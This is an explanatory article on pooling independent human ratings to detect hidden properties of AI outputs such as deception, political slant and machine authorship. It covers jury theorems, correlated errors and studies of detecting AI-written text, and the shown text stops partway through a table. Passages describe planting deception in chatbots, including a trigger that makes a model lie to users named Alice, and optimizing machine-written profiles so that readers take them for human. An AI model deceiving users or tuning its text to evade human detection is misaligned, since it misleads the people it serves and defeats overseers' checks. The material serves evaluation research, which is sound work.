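# Aggregating independent human ratings to detect hidden properties of AI model outputs

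## What is being detected, and how ratings are pooled

People who read a text from an AI system often cannot tell whether it contains a lie, leans toward one political party, or was written by a machine. These are hidden properties, meaning features of an output, or of the system behind it, that readers have to infer because the text does not show them directly. One way to look for a hidden property is to ask many people, called raters, to judge the same output separately, and then pool their answers into one verdict or score. Research papers also call raters annotators, judges or evaluators.

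Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether a cancelled flight entitles her to a refund, and the chatbot says no but offers her a voucher. A hundred raters each read this reply alone and judge whether it is deceptive, and 62 say it is. The reply may be a lie that most people noticed, the raters may dislike airlines, or they may call about 62% of all refusals deceptive, including honest ones. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing something about what a chatbot is, what "deceptive" means, and how the same raters judge honest replies.

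### Language models and training on human approval

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly making this prediction and adding the result to the text. This procedure alone doesn't make it answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a model at this early stage receives the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model adds "George W. Bush" and then continues with unrelated fragments like those found on web pages. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. A chatbot is a language model that has been further trained to take turns in a conversation and reply to what the user has asked.

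Part of that training relies on human approval, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They show raters two or more replies to the same request and record which one the raters prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores replies to predict how much people would like them. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

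The usual link between numbers and choices, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If reply A has the score r_A and reply B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a predicted probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

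The scores measure preference rather than truth. Lambert points out that the chosen reply is often incorrect and only better than the alternatives shown, which may all be wrong too. This matters when a crowd is asked to spot deception, because the chatbot's developers have probably already tuned its replies to please people much like the raters, which makes a warm and confident manner weak evidence of honesty.

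### What counts as the property

"Deceptive" can mean several things. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use the term strategic deception only for a system that systematically attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. By that definition, the airline chatbot is not deceiving anyone if it has the refund rules wrong, or if it makes up a rule with no aim (called a hallucination). Role-play is harder to classify, because a chatbot that speaks a liar's lines in a story may be no more deceptive than an actor playing a liar. The words can be identical in all of these cases, so a rater who sees only the reply may not be able to tell them apart.

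Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend that researchers adopt a practice from the social sciences and explicitly define a broad idea in terms of things people can observe before writing any instructions for raters. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. A researcher could ask raters outright whether a text is demeaning, or could list particular patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and have raters count them. Without such a definition, raters fall back on their own understandings, which may contradict one another. Some of the hundred airline raters may have voted on whether the reply was false and others on whether it was unhelpful.

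Properties also differ in whether they exist independently of the ratings. Whether the chatbot lied about the refund depends on the airline's rules and on what went on inside the system, so a hundred raters can all be wrong about it. Slant depends partly on how a text strikes readers, and if readers across the political spectrum find a text slanted, it is hard to see how they could all be mistaken. A panel can still mislead if its members are too alike, since ratings from a hundred voters of one party measure only how the text strikes that party. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) lists sentiment and artistic merit among the fields where a well-defined objective truth does not always exist.

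The line between the two kinds is blurry. A researcher can count which party's arguments a text leaves out without asking anyone how the text feels. Deception depends on a model's beliefs and goals, and Smith and colleagues think that in the worst case there may be no determinate answer about what those are, even though deception looks like a matter of fact.

### Where the answer key comes from

To test whether pooled ratings work, a researcher has to compare them with ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which outputs have the property.

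The most direct way to establish which outputs have a property is to plant it. For example, an experimenter can secretly instruct a chatbot to misstate the refund rules in half of its conversations. The experimenter then knows which conversations had the instruction, but is less certain of what the chatbot did in them. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model told to play a deceiver necessarily intends to deceive anyone. They have similar doubts about a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, since that behavior may be only a reflex. Raters who catch planted lies could therefore still miss lies that a model tells without instruction.

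Experts can also check the outputs later. For example, a lawyer can look up the refund rules after the raters have voted. This is slow and works only for questions experts can settle, and an expert's label is still a human judgement. Sometimes the crowd produces the reference labels. Ibrahim and colleagues note that about 25,000 online workers supplied the roughly 14 million labels of ImageNet, an image collection used to train a generation of vision systems. Wallach and colleagues caution that wide use of a set of labels does not prove that anyone has validated them.

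Often there is no answer key. For example, no document records whether the chatbot meant to mislead the customer. Researchers then have only the ratings, and they use statistical methods to estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among raters.

### Three rating formats

The airline raters answered a yes/no question, so a researcher can pool their answers by counting them. The vote share for "deceptive" is 0.62, so the majority verdict is "deceptive". The majority verdict omits the margin, so a 51–49 vote and a 95–5 vote give the same result. A researcher can also give more weight to the votes of more accurate raters, although Ibrahim and colleagues note that the weights are difficult to estimate.

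Raters might score how deceptive the reply is on a scale from 1 (entirely honest) to 5 (plainly deceptive), and the researcher takes the mean. This captures degrees of opinion but hides disagreement. A mean of 3 can come from a hundred raters who all chose 3, or from fifty who chose 1 and fifty who chose 5. The mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be true. A researcher who distrusts that assumption can convert the scores to yes/no answers using any of four cutoffs, for example by counting every 4 and 5 as a yes.

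The remaining common format is a choice between two outputs: which of these replies is more deceptive? Pooling gives a win rate, the share of comparisons that an output or a system wins. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses).

If 48 raters pick reply A, 32 pick reply B and 20 call it a tie, A's win rate is 0.58, counting each tie as half a win. Many researchers let raters grade how strongly they prefer a reply, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Lambert describes an eight-step scale with no midpoint, which forces raters to choose a side. Researchers can also take the majority choice for each comparison. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), three raters chose between "Example 1 wins", "Example 2 wins" and "Tie". With three raters and three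 options, each rater can choose a different option, which leaves no majority. Raters who compare replies don't have to decide how deceptive a reply must be to count as deceptive, but their choices only show how the replies rank against each other, so a deceptive reply can still win if the other is deceptive too.

The best rating format depends on how people think about the property. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five raters judged each reply on a five-point scale for content, a three-point scale for style and a yes/no question for whether the reply was reasonable. The researchers considered having raters compare replies for reasonableness but decided against it, reasoning that if people see reasonableness as something a reply either has or lacks, a forced choice between two replies mostly adds noise. Lying may well be an either-or property too,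 while slant seems more like a matter of degree.

### Chance, hits and false alarms

The chance level is the score that raters with no information would get. For a yes/no question with equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies, it is 50%. When raters must pick the one deceptive reply out of m, it is 1/m, so 25% for four replies. But if only 10% of replies are deceptive, a rater who calls them all honest without reading them is right 90% of the time.

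For this reason researchers split accuracy into two numbers. The hit rate is how often raters flag outputs that have the property, and the false-alarm rate is how often they flag outputs that don't. A rater who flags 40 of 50 deceptive replies and 30 of 50 honest ones has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 60%. The 62 votes against the airline chatbot are weak evidence of deception if the same crowd casts 60 votes against an honest refusal.

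*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how the hit rate and false-alarm rate separate a rater's skill from their readiness to say yes. In this theory, which psychologists have also applied to lie detection, each reply produces some amount of suspicion, and the rater says yes when it passes a personal threshold. To adapt the paper's example, suppose honest replies produce an average suspicion of 0 and deceptive ones an average of 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A rater with a threshold of 0.5 flags 93% of the deceptive replies and 31% of the honest ones. If the same rater lowers the threshold to −0.5, the hit rate rises to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 69%. On an even mix of replies, accuracy falls from 81% to 65%, although the rater is just as able to tell deceptive replies from honest ones.

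Sensitivity, written d′, is the same for both thresholds. It is the distance between the two averages in units of the spread, calculated as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Here it equals 2. A d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell the two kinds of reply apart. The measure is independent of the threshold only if suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful.

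### One output or a whole system

Researchers can ask an output-level question, such as whether a reply is deceptive, or a system-level question, such as whether a chatbot tends to deceive. System-level questions require far less of each rater, because researchers can pool ratings across many outputs as well as many people.

Suppose that raters flag 50% of the replies from a chatbot that often deceives and 40% of the replies from an honest one. A single flag is weak evidence of which chatbot wrote a reply. If both were equally likely to have written it, the flag raises the probability that it came from the deceptive one from 50% to about 56%. With 1,000 replies from each chatbot, one rating per reply, and independent ratings, the expected gap is ten percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of its random variation) of about 2.2 points. Chance alone would almost never produce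 a gap that large, so the researcher can tell the chatbots apart, but still can't tell which replies were lies.

A thousand ratings of one reply can't replace ratings of a thousand replies, because if that one reply happens to be curt, every rater sees the curtness. Over a thousand replies, the curt and friendly ones tend to even out, unless one chatbot is habitually curt. The choice of replies also matters, since replies to refund questions support no conclusion about medical advice.

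Researchers do not always separate the two questions. Smith and colleagues discuss MASK, a standard test of honesty in language models, which its makers presented as a measure of how prone a model is to lie. MASK labels every reply to compute that score, and other researchers have since used it to evaluate deception detection. However, labels that are reliable enough to estimate an average can be too unreliable to judge a single reply.

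### Shared errors, reliability and validity

Pooling cancels mistakes only where raters make different ones. Formally, the raters must be conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one rater's verdict carries no information about another's. If the refund reply is a lie, learning that Anna called it honest should not change anyone's guess about what Ben called it. Raters who meet this condition may still agree often, because they all respond to the same truth. The condition rules out error correlation, the tendency to be wrong on the same outputs. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that majority voting implicitly assumes both this independence and equal accuracy among the raters.

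Researchers can partly protect the independence of ratings by procedure. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored the same pairs of texts in random order, without knowing which model had written each text or what the other raters thought. These precautions stop raters from copying one another or favouring a brand, but they don't remove biases that raters share, such as trusting long answers with neat headings.

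Length and headings in that case are shared artefacts, meaning features that push many raters' judgements in the same direction but are not the property being detected. Lambert names several that affect preference ratings, including wordiness, formatting, flattery and the opening words of a reply. Adding raters makes the pooled rating more precise but does not remove the error that a shared artefact causes.

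A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, as when one panel casts 62 votes against the airline chatbot and a second panel of a hundred casts 61. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, so the 62 votes are a valid sign of deception only if deception prompted them. If both panels were reacting to a curt refusal, the result would be reliable but not valid. Wallach and colleagues describe one check for this problem, called discriminant validity, in which the researcher compares the ratings with separate measurements of something that ought to be different, such as curtness. If the two are nearly the same, the researcher has a reason to suspect that the ratings are not valid.

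## When many weak judgements beat chance

A panel of raters that decides by majority vote can be right far more often than any of its members, even if each member is right only slightly more often than wrong, as long as they judge independently. The French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now known as Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. Much of the later work on the theorem concerns how it fails, and those failures determine how strongly 62 votes against an airline chatbot should count as evidence.

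### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every rater picks the correct answer with the same probability p, and that the raters are right or wrong independently of one another. For an odd number of raters n, which rules out ties, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

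Here k is the number of raters who are right, C(n, k) is the number of possible sets of k raters, and the rest of the expression is the probability that the raters in a particular set are right and all the others are wrong. If p is above 0.5, the sum grows with every two raters added and approaches 1. If p is below 0.5, it shrinks toward 0, so a larger panel is worse.

The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) works by adding two raters to a panel. Their votes can change the verdict only if the panel was decided by one vote. In that case, they correct a wrong verdict if both new raters are right, and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. If each rater is right with probability p, a correction is p/(1 − p) times as likely as a new error, so the extra pair helps whenever p is above 0.5.

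When individual raters are weak, adding more of them improves accuracy slowly. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) cites an earlier summary of 39 lie-detection studies in which people were right 56.6% of the time on average. If raters with that accuracy were independent, the majority of three would be right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 about 67%, and the majority of 101 about 91%. Raters don't need to be equally accurate. *More, better or different?* (2024) reviews versions of Condorcet's jury theorem for independent voters of unequal accuracy, which depend on the group's average accuracy.

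Once the votes are in, the margin gives more information than the size of the panel. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a lead of d votes is right as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

With 14 independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 93.8% of cases overall, but in only 84.5% of cases where the vote is 8–6. The second figure depends only on the size of the lead, so a 51–49 majority of equally accurate voters is also right 84.5% of the time. If raters are each right 56.6% of the time, a 51–50 majority is no more likely to be right than a single rater, while a 62–38 majority is right 99.8% of the time.

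A simple majority is also not always the best rule. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority voting minimises errors when raters are equally accurate and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. If only one reply in ten is deceptive and 101 raters are each 56.6% accurate, at least 55 must vote "deceptive" for deception to be more likely than honesty.

### When raters share their errors

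The 99.8% figure is hard to believe for the airline chatbot because it depends on raters making independent errors. Let r be the correlation between any two raters' errors, from 0 when the errors are unrelated to 1 when they are identical.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, work out what this correlation costs. They study teams of language models, but they take the formula from survey statistics, and it applies equally to people. Score each rater 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score of n independent raters has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the raters are correlated, every pair adds some shared variation, and the total becomes

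p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

An independent panel would have the same variance if its size were

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the effective number of raters. It can never exceed 1/r, however many people the researcher recruits. With r = 0.1, 101 raters count as about 9, and a million raters count as 10. Bertalanič and Fortuna then approximate the accuracy of the majority with the normal curve:

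P(majority right) ≈ Φ((p − 0.5) / √(p(1 − p)/n_eff)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. For p = 0.566 and r = 0.1, this gives 66% with 101 raters and still 66% with a million. Even r = 0.01 lowers the accuracy of the 101 raters from 91% to 83%.

Shared beliefs about what lying looks like could be one source of correlated errors among raters. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a 2011 meta-analysis of human lie judgments, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). If raters judge chatbots the same way, a clumsy but honest reply will look like a lie to many of them.

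Recruiting different kinds of people can help more than recruiting more people of the same kind. Bertalanič and Fortuna extend their formula to panels made up of several groups, with one correlation inside each group and a lower one between groups. If 100 raters come from a single group with a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 9 independent raters. If they come from four groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group and 0.02 between groups, they count as about 20.

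Selecting the most confident raters may make a panel less accurate on new questions. In *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, Shirasuna, Honda and colleagues (2023) asked roughly 300 online workers in Japan questions such as which of two cities has more inhabitants, then simulated panels from their answers. People who were very confident about one question tended to answer the other questions similarly. Panels of such people generally did well on the question used to select them, but their accuracy sometimes fell sharply on new ones.

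### Outputs that fool most raters

The effective number of raters summarises shared errors in a single figure, which can hide the outputs that most raters get wrong. Suppose that raters are right 90% of the time on 40% of outputs, and right 40% of the time on the remaining 60%. An individual rater is right 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60% of the time, which is above chance. But the majority vote of a large panel is wrong on nearly all the harder outputs, so the panel's accuracy approaches 40%.

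The decline appears only in larger panels. Even if raters judge each output independently, a panel of three is right 60% of the time, the same as one rater, but a panel of 11 is right 55% of the time and a panel of 101 only 41%. A pilot study with three raters per output would therefore not reveal the decline.

The correlation formula doesn't reveal the problem here either. Across all outputs, two raters in this example have an error correlation of 0.25, so the panel is worth at most four independent raters. For four raters, the normal approximation gives an accuracy of 66%, but the true limit is 40%. The approximation assumes that the share of right votes varies from output to output roughly along a bell curve, but in this example the share is either about 90% or about 40%.

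For a very large panel, the useful measure is the share of outputs on which more than half of the raters are right. If independent raters average above 50% accuracy on the same output, the panel's majority is guaranteed to be right about it. Studies usually report accuracy averaged over different outputs, which gives no such guarantee.

### Choosing the cut-off

A panel can also fail because its members' thresholds for saying yes are too high, even when they can tell the two kinds of output apart. Lie detection is a clear example, and people are so poor at it that Klein and Epley (2015), in *Group discussion improves lie detection*, tested whether discussion helps. Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. On average, people correctly judged 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. The average d′ was 0.24, so their suspicion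 of lies and of truths overlapped almost completely.

The average lie gets 47% "lie" votes and the average true statement gets 39%. Both shares are below half, so a very large panel that decides by majority calls every statement true, and on an even mix of lies and truths it is right 50% of the time. If the researcher instead flags every statement with more than 43% "lie" votes, the difference between the two shares can help separate lies from truths. The table shows what would happen if every lie drew exactly the average share for lies, every true statement drew exactly the average share for true statements, and raters were independent.

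| Raters | Share of "lie" votes needed to flag | Lies flagged | Truths passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one vote | 47% | 61% | 54% |
| 101 | more than 50% | 27% | 99% | 63% |
| 101 | more than 43% | 79% | 80% | 79% |
| 1,001 | more than 50% | 3% | over 99% | 51% |
| 1,001 | more than 43% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Under the majority rule, going from 101 raters to 1,001 makes the panel worse.

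The researcher can find the 43% cut-off only by using statements already known to be true or false. A 45% share of "lie" votes suggests a lie if the panel is trusting, but not if it is suspicious, and the votes alone don't show which kind of panel it is. Bond and DePaulo found that groups who caught more lies also misjudged more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). They concluded that studies differ mostly in people's thresholds for calling a statement a lie, rather than in their ability to tell lies from truths. After allowing for sampling error, the share of statements that people judged true had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across studies.

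A shift of that size is enough to ruin the cut-off. If a panel is 8 points more suspicious than average, true statements draw 47% "lie" votes, the same share that lies draw from an average panel. With 101 raters, the 43% cut-off would then flag 79% of true statements as lies.

In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people were more inclined to suspect a lie when they read a transcript than when they watched a recording with sound, although they were not significantly better or worse at telling lies from truth. A cut-off set using video interviews could therefore be wrong for chatbot text. The known cases should come from the same kind of output as the unknown ones, and the same kind of raters should judge them under the same instructions.

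The cut-off also depends on how common lies are. Experiments rarely vary this, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls their even split between lies and truths ubiquitous. If only 10% of statements are lies, the 43% rule with 101 raters still catches 79% of them, but about 70% of the statements it flags are true. The cut-off with the fewest errors then rises to about 50%, so the majority rule becomes the best choice. It catches only 27% of the lies and is right 92% of the time, compared with 90% for a rule that calls every statement true.

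These figures are a best case because they assume that every lie gets "lie" votes from 47% of raters. In practice, a smooth liar may get 30% and a nervous truth-teller 60%. More raters would give a more precise measure of those shares, but no single cut-off would classify both people correctly.

### A measured gain

In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) measured how much pooling helps on a related task. They reused an experiment in which people rated news headlines on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" to be real. Half of the headlines were genuine. In the other half, the experimenters had swapped the social groups, so a headline about men being more satisfied with their finances than women became one about women being more satisfied than men. Individuals were right 55% of the time. Averaging the ratings of eight people at a time raised accuracy to 61.1%.

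The gain is small, but under the theorem a panel of that size wouldn't gain much more. Eight independent raters who are each right 55% of the time would be right about 61% of the time by majority vote, with ties settled by a coin toss. The comparison is rough because five-point ratings carry more information than yes/no votes, which could offset some of the raters' shared error.

People shared some errors, which Abels and Lenaerts measured with the Q-statistic. Q is 0 when two people's mistakes are unrelated and 1 when one person is never wrong on an item that the other got right, or the reverse. It averaged 0.387 between people and 0.855 between language models. For two raters with 55% accuracy, a Q of 0.387 corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.2, which would cap the effective number of raters at five and limit a yes/no vote among eight people to about 57% accuracy. The actual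 result was better, which may be due to the information in the five-point ratings. The conversion may also be too crude, since the pairs of people varied widely.

The results for each type of headline are more revealing than the overall average:

| Headlines | One person | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, altered | 65% | 79% |
| Age, genuine | 65% | 75% |
| Gender, altered | 57% | 67% |
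| Gender, genuine | 53% | 55% |
| Ethnicity, genuine | 48% | 48% |
| Age, altered | 44% | 43% |

Pooling helped on the types of headline where individuals were right more than half the time, but not on the two where they were usually wrong. If all headlines of a type were equally hard, the majority vote of an unlimited crowd would be right on four types and wrong on two, for an accuracy of 67%.

Abels and Lenaerts got past that level by giving some people's ratings more weight than others'. Groups of eight reached 67.1% with one fixed weight per person and 74.9% with separate weights for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity. A program learned these weights from other headlines with known answers, so, as with the cut-off, the improvement depended on having an answer key for similar cases. The study used a single set of headlines, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other material.

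### How many ratings a study needs

To judge a single output, a researcher can turn the normal approximation around and solve for the number of raters. The panel needs an effective size of

n_eff = z² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²,

where z is 1.28 for a majority that is right 90% of the time, 1.645 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%. Independent raters with 56.6% accuracy would have to number about 93, 153 and 305. Better raters reduce the cost enormously. If each is right 80% of the time, seven are enough for 95%.

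Correlation raises these numbers and can make the target impossible. The number of people to recruit is

n = n_eff × (1 − r) / (1 − r × n_eff),

and the formula has a solution only if r × n_eff is below 1. To get the equivalent of 153 independent raters, a researcher needs about 640 people if r is 0.005. If r is 0.01, no number of people will do, because the panel can never be worth more than 100. For the average lies and truths that Bond and DePaulo report, with the cut-off set between the two vote shares, 95% accuracy on both kinds takes about 410 independent raters for every statement.

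For a system-level question, the researcher needs only enough ratings to detect a difference in flag rates. Let h be the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate, and λ the share of a chatbot's replies that are lies. Raters will flag a share

f + λ(h − f)

of its replies. With h at 47% and f at 39%, a chatbot that always lies gets 8 points more flags than an honest one. If it lies in a fifth of its replies, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points. The next table gives the number of replies needed from each chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a conventional 5% significance test, with one independent rating per reply.

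| Share of replies that are lies | Gap in flag rate | Replies from each chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 points | about 600 |
| 50% | 4 points | about 2,400 |
| 20% | 1.6 points | about 14,700 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of replies needed, so detecting occasional lying takes many replies with raters this weak. Improving the raters enough to double the distance between h and f cuts the required number to about a quarter.

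A fixed budget of ratings goes furthest when the researcher spreads it over many replies. Suppose that two ratings of the same reply have a correlation of 0.1, for whatever reason, including that the reply really is a lie. With a flag rate near 50%, 1,000 replies rated once each give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A hundred replies rated ten times each give 2.2 points, and ten replies rated a hundred times each give 5.2. (Psychologists use a close relative of this arithmetic, the Spearman–Brown formula, to predict how reliable an average rating will be.)

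These calculations also assume that f is the same for both chatbots. The same people should rate both, in mixed order, so that a rater who is quick to flag replies raises both flag rates equally. This doesn't help if one chatbot's honest replies sound more suspicious than the other's.

### Jury theorems for dependent voters

Theorists have tried to find out how much dependence a majority can tolerate. In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved a version of the theorem in which voters may be dependent, which *More, better or different?* includes among its earlier results. The general idea is that a majority still beats its average member if the correlation between votes is low enough. A standard inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, gives a limit that holds however the dependence arises. For a very large panel, the majority is sure to do at least as well as the average rater if

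r ≤ ((p − 0.5)/p)².

With p = 0.566 the limit is about 0.014, and with p = 0.6 it is about 0.028. The raters who were right on 90% or 40% of judgements, depending on the output, had a correlation of 0.25, far above the limit. Above the limit, p and r no longer guarantee that the panel will succeed, though it still can.

Raters' votes become dependent when some of them copy an opinion leader. Suppose each rater judges independently but then, with probability π, drops that judgement and copies the leader, such as the first verdict posted on a rating website. If the leader is wrong, a rater votes correctly only by ignoring the leader and judging correctly, which has probability (1 − π)p. A large panel can overrule the leader only if this probability is above one half. For p = 0.566, π has to stay below about 12%. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) proves a more general version that allows raters of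 different accuracy and more than two options, and connects the leader's influence to the largest correlation between any two voters. Because correlation varies from pair to pair, no single value of r is a universal limit for the group.

Independence alone isn't enough for the theorem to hold either. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) considers independent voters whose accuracies come from a random draw that favours neither competence nor incompetence. As the number of such voters grows, their majority verdict almost surely fails to become reliable in the way Condorcet described. A researcher who relies on the theorem therefore needs evidence that the raters are better than chance on the material they are rating.

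In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the two assumptions of most jury theorems, that voters are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, are in tension. Raters who read the same reply are exposed to the same tone, topic and misleading details, so their votes are correlated. A theorist can restore independence by looking at one reply at a time, with these features fixed. But some replies mislead most readers, and on those replies the raters are no longer more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

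The modest claim has its own condition, called tendency to competence. Outputs on which raters are right 60% of the time must be at least as common as outputs on which they are right 40% of the time, and likewise for 70% and 30%, and every other pair that adds up to 100%. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time on 70% of outputs, and 40% of the time on the other 30%. A single rater is right 54% of the time, and a panel of 101, judging each output independently, is right about 69% of the time. Adding more raters brings the panel's accuracy closer to 70% but never above it, because the panel becomes almost certain to be wrong on the outputs that mislead most raters.

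## Telling machine-written text from human writing

Whether a person or a language model wrote a text is one of the easier hidden properties to study, because researchers can create a test by mixing human-written and model-generated texts. In one series of experiments, thousands of ordinary readers did no better than chance at telling them apart, while a panel of five people in another misclassified one of 300 articles.

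### Readers who share the wrong cues

*Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read short self-descriptions from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelancing site Guru, mixed with machine-written imitations. The imitations came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI models from 2019 and 2020, which the researchers trained on tens of thousands of real profiles. In the three main experiments, each participant judged 12 or 16 profiles, half of them machine-written, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 52%. Accuracy was no higher among participants who could earn a bonus for correct answers, or among those who learned after every judgement whether they had been right.

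The judges still agreed with each other more often than chance would predict. At least four out of five judges called a profile human for 23% of profiles, compared with the 16% expected from random answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone always agrees, was 0.067. Jakesch and colleagues calculate that accuracy would have been 62% to 66% if valid cues had caused this agreement. Since accuracy stayed near 50%, most of what the judges agreed about was unrelated to who wrote the profile.

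A larger panel can't correct errors that its members share. A kappa of 0.067 is roughly the correlation between two readers' verdicts on the same profile. Even with a correlation this low, by the Spearman–Brown formula, the vote shares from two separate panels of 100 would correlate at about 0.88. The measurement would therefore be very reliable but have almost no validity. The underlying vote shares would vary from profile to profile with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, while human and machine-written profiles would differ by only 4 points on average, even at the best accuracy figure of 52%. An unlimited panel would be right about 56% of the time.

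To find out what the readers were agreeing about, Jakesch and colleagues fitted two regression models to the same 15 features of the profiles. One model predicted which profiles readers suspected, and the other predicted which profiles a machine had really written. Some of the results:

| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | It really pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | a machine | a machine |
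| Nonsense | a machine | a machine |
| Grammatical mistakes | a machine | a person |
| Long words | a machine | a person |
| Rare word pairs | a machine | a person |
| Contractions | a person | a machine |
| First-person pronouns | a person | neither |
| Words about family | a person | neither |

Readers noticed repetition but gave it too little weight. When a profile was repetitive, the odds that a machine had written it were 47% higher, but the odds that readers suspected a machine were only 8% higher. Useless and misleading cues cancelled what readers gained from the good ones.

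A separate group of 1,350 people, asked only about repetition, nonsense and grammar, labeled the texts for those features. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that readers who relied on repetition and nonsense alone would have reached 59% accuracy. So people could perceive part of the signal but lost it when they had to judge authorship. A researcher who knows who wrote a set of texts could instead ask people whether each text repeats itself, then use a statistical model to infer authorship from their answers. This approach depends on machine-written text keeping the same features, and GPT-2's repetitiveness is a poor guide to later systems.

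Shared cues also make a crowd predictable. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict the readers' verdicts, with about 58% accuracy. In the last three experiments, they used the programs to select machine-written profiles, or steer their generation, so that readers would be more likely to judge them human. One of the resulting profiles begins "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two." New participants judged these optimized profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written. If every optimized profile had exactly a 65.7% chance of being judged human by each reader, a majority of 25 independent readers would call 95% of the profiles human.

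The crowd's votes did distinguish the optimized profiles from the real ones, with a 14-point gap between the two vote shares, but in the wrong direction. A researcher who knew about the manipulation could flag profiles that seem too human, but a forger who expected this could aim for an average score.

### A panel that made one mistake in 300

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked a very different panel the same question. They ran five experiments, each with 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 machine-written counterparts. The model received the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length of each real article, so the two versions matched in topic. Raters saw the articles in random order and without titles, because titles would have revealed the pairs. For each article, they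 gave a verdict, a confidence score from 1 to 5, and a paragraph of explanation.

Each experiment was harder than the last. The first used GPT-4o, the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the third GPT-4o with every sentence paraphrased. The fourth used o1-pro, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. The fifth used "humanized" articles, which o1-pro wrote with instructions to avoid the features that reveal machine writing.

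Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing took part in the first experiment only. They flagged 56.7% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human ones. With four people and 60 articles, that difference is too small to distinguish from guessing. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the 4.39 average among people who could do the task, so confidence would have been a poor way to pick good raters.

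The unsuccessful raters' explanations repeat some of the mistakes in the profile experiments. These raters treated fancy vocabulary as a sign of a machine and expected people to write more grammatically than machines do. The successful raters knew that professional writers make more grammatical errors than these models, and they looked for words that the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Raters relied on the same wrong cues in both studies, despite the different kinds of text and much newer models, which suggests that readers in general rely on them.

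The successful raters, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, were five people who often used language models for writing tasks. Each judged all 300 articles. The table shows their published rates converted into counts.

| Rater | A clue this person favoured | Humanized articles caught, of 30 | Human articles wrongly flagged in that round, of 30 | Errors on all 300 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
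| Expert 1 | typical machine-chosen names | 27 | 7 | 15 |
| Expert 2 | overused words, grammar | 26 | 3 | 36 |
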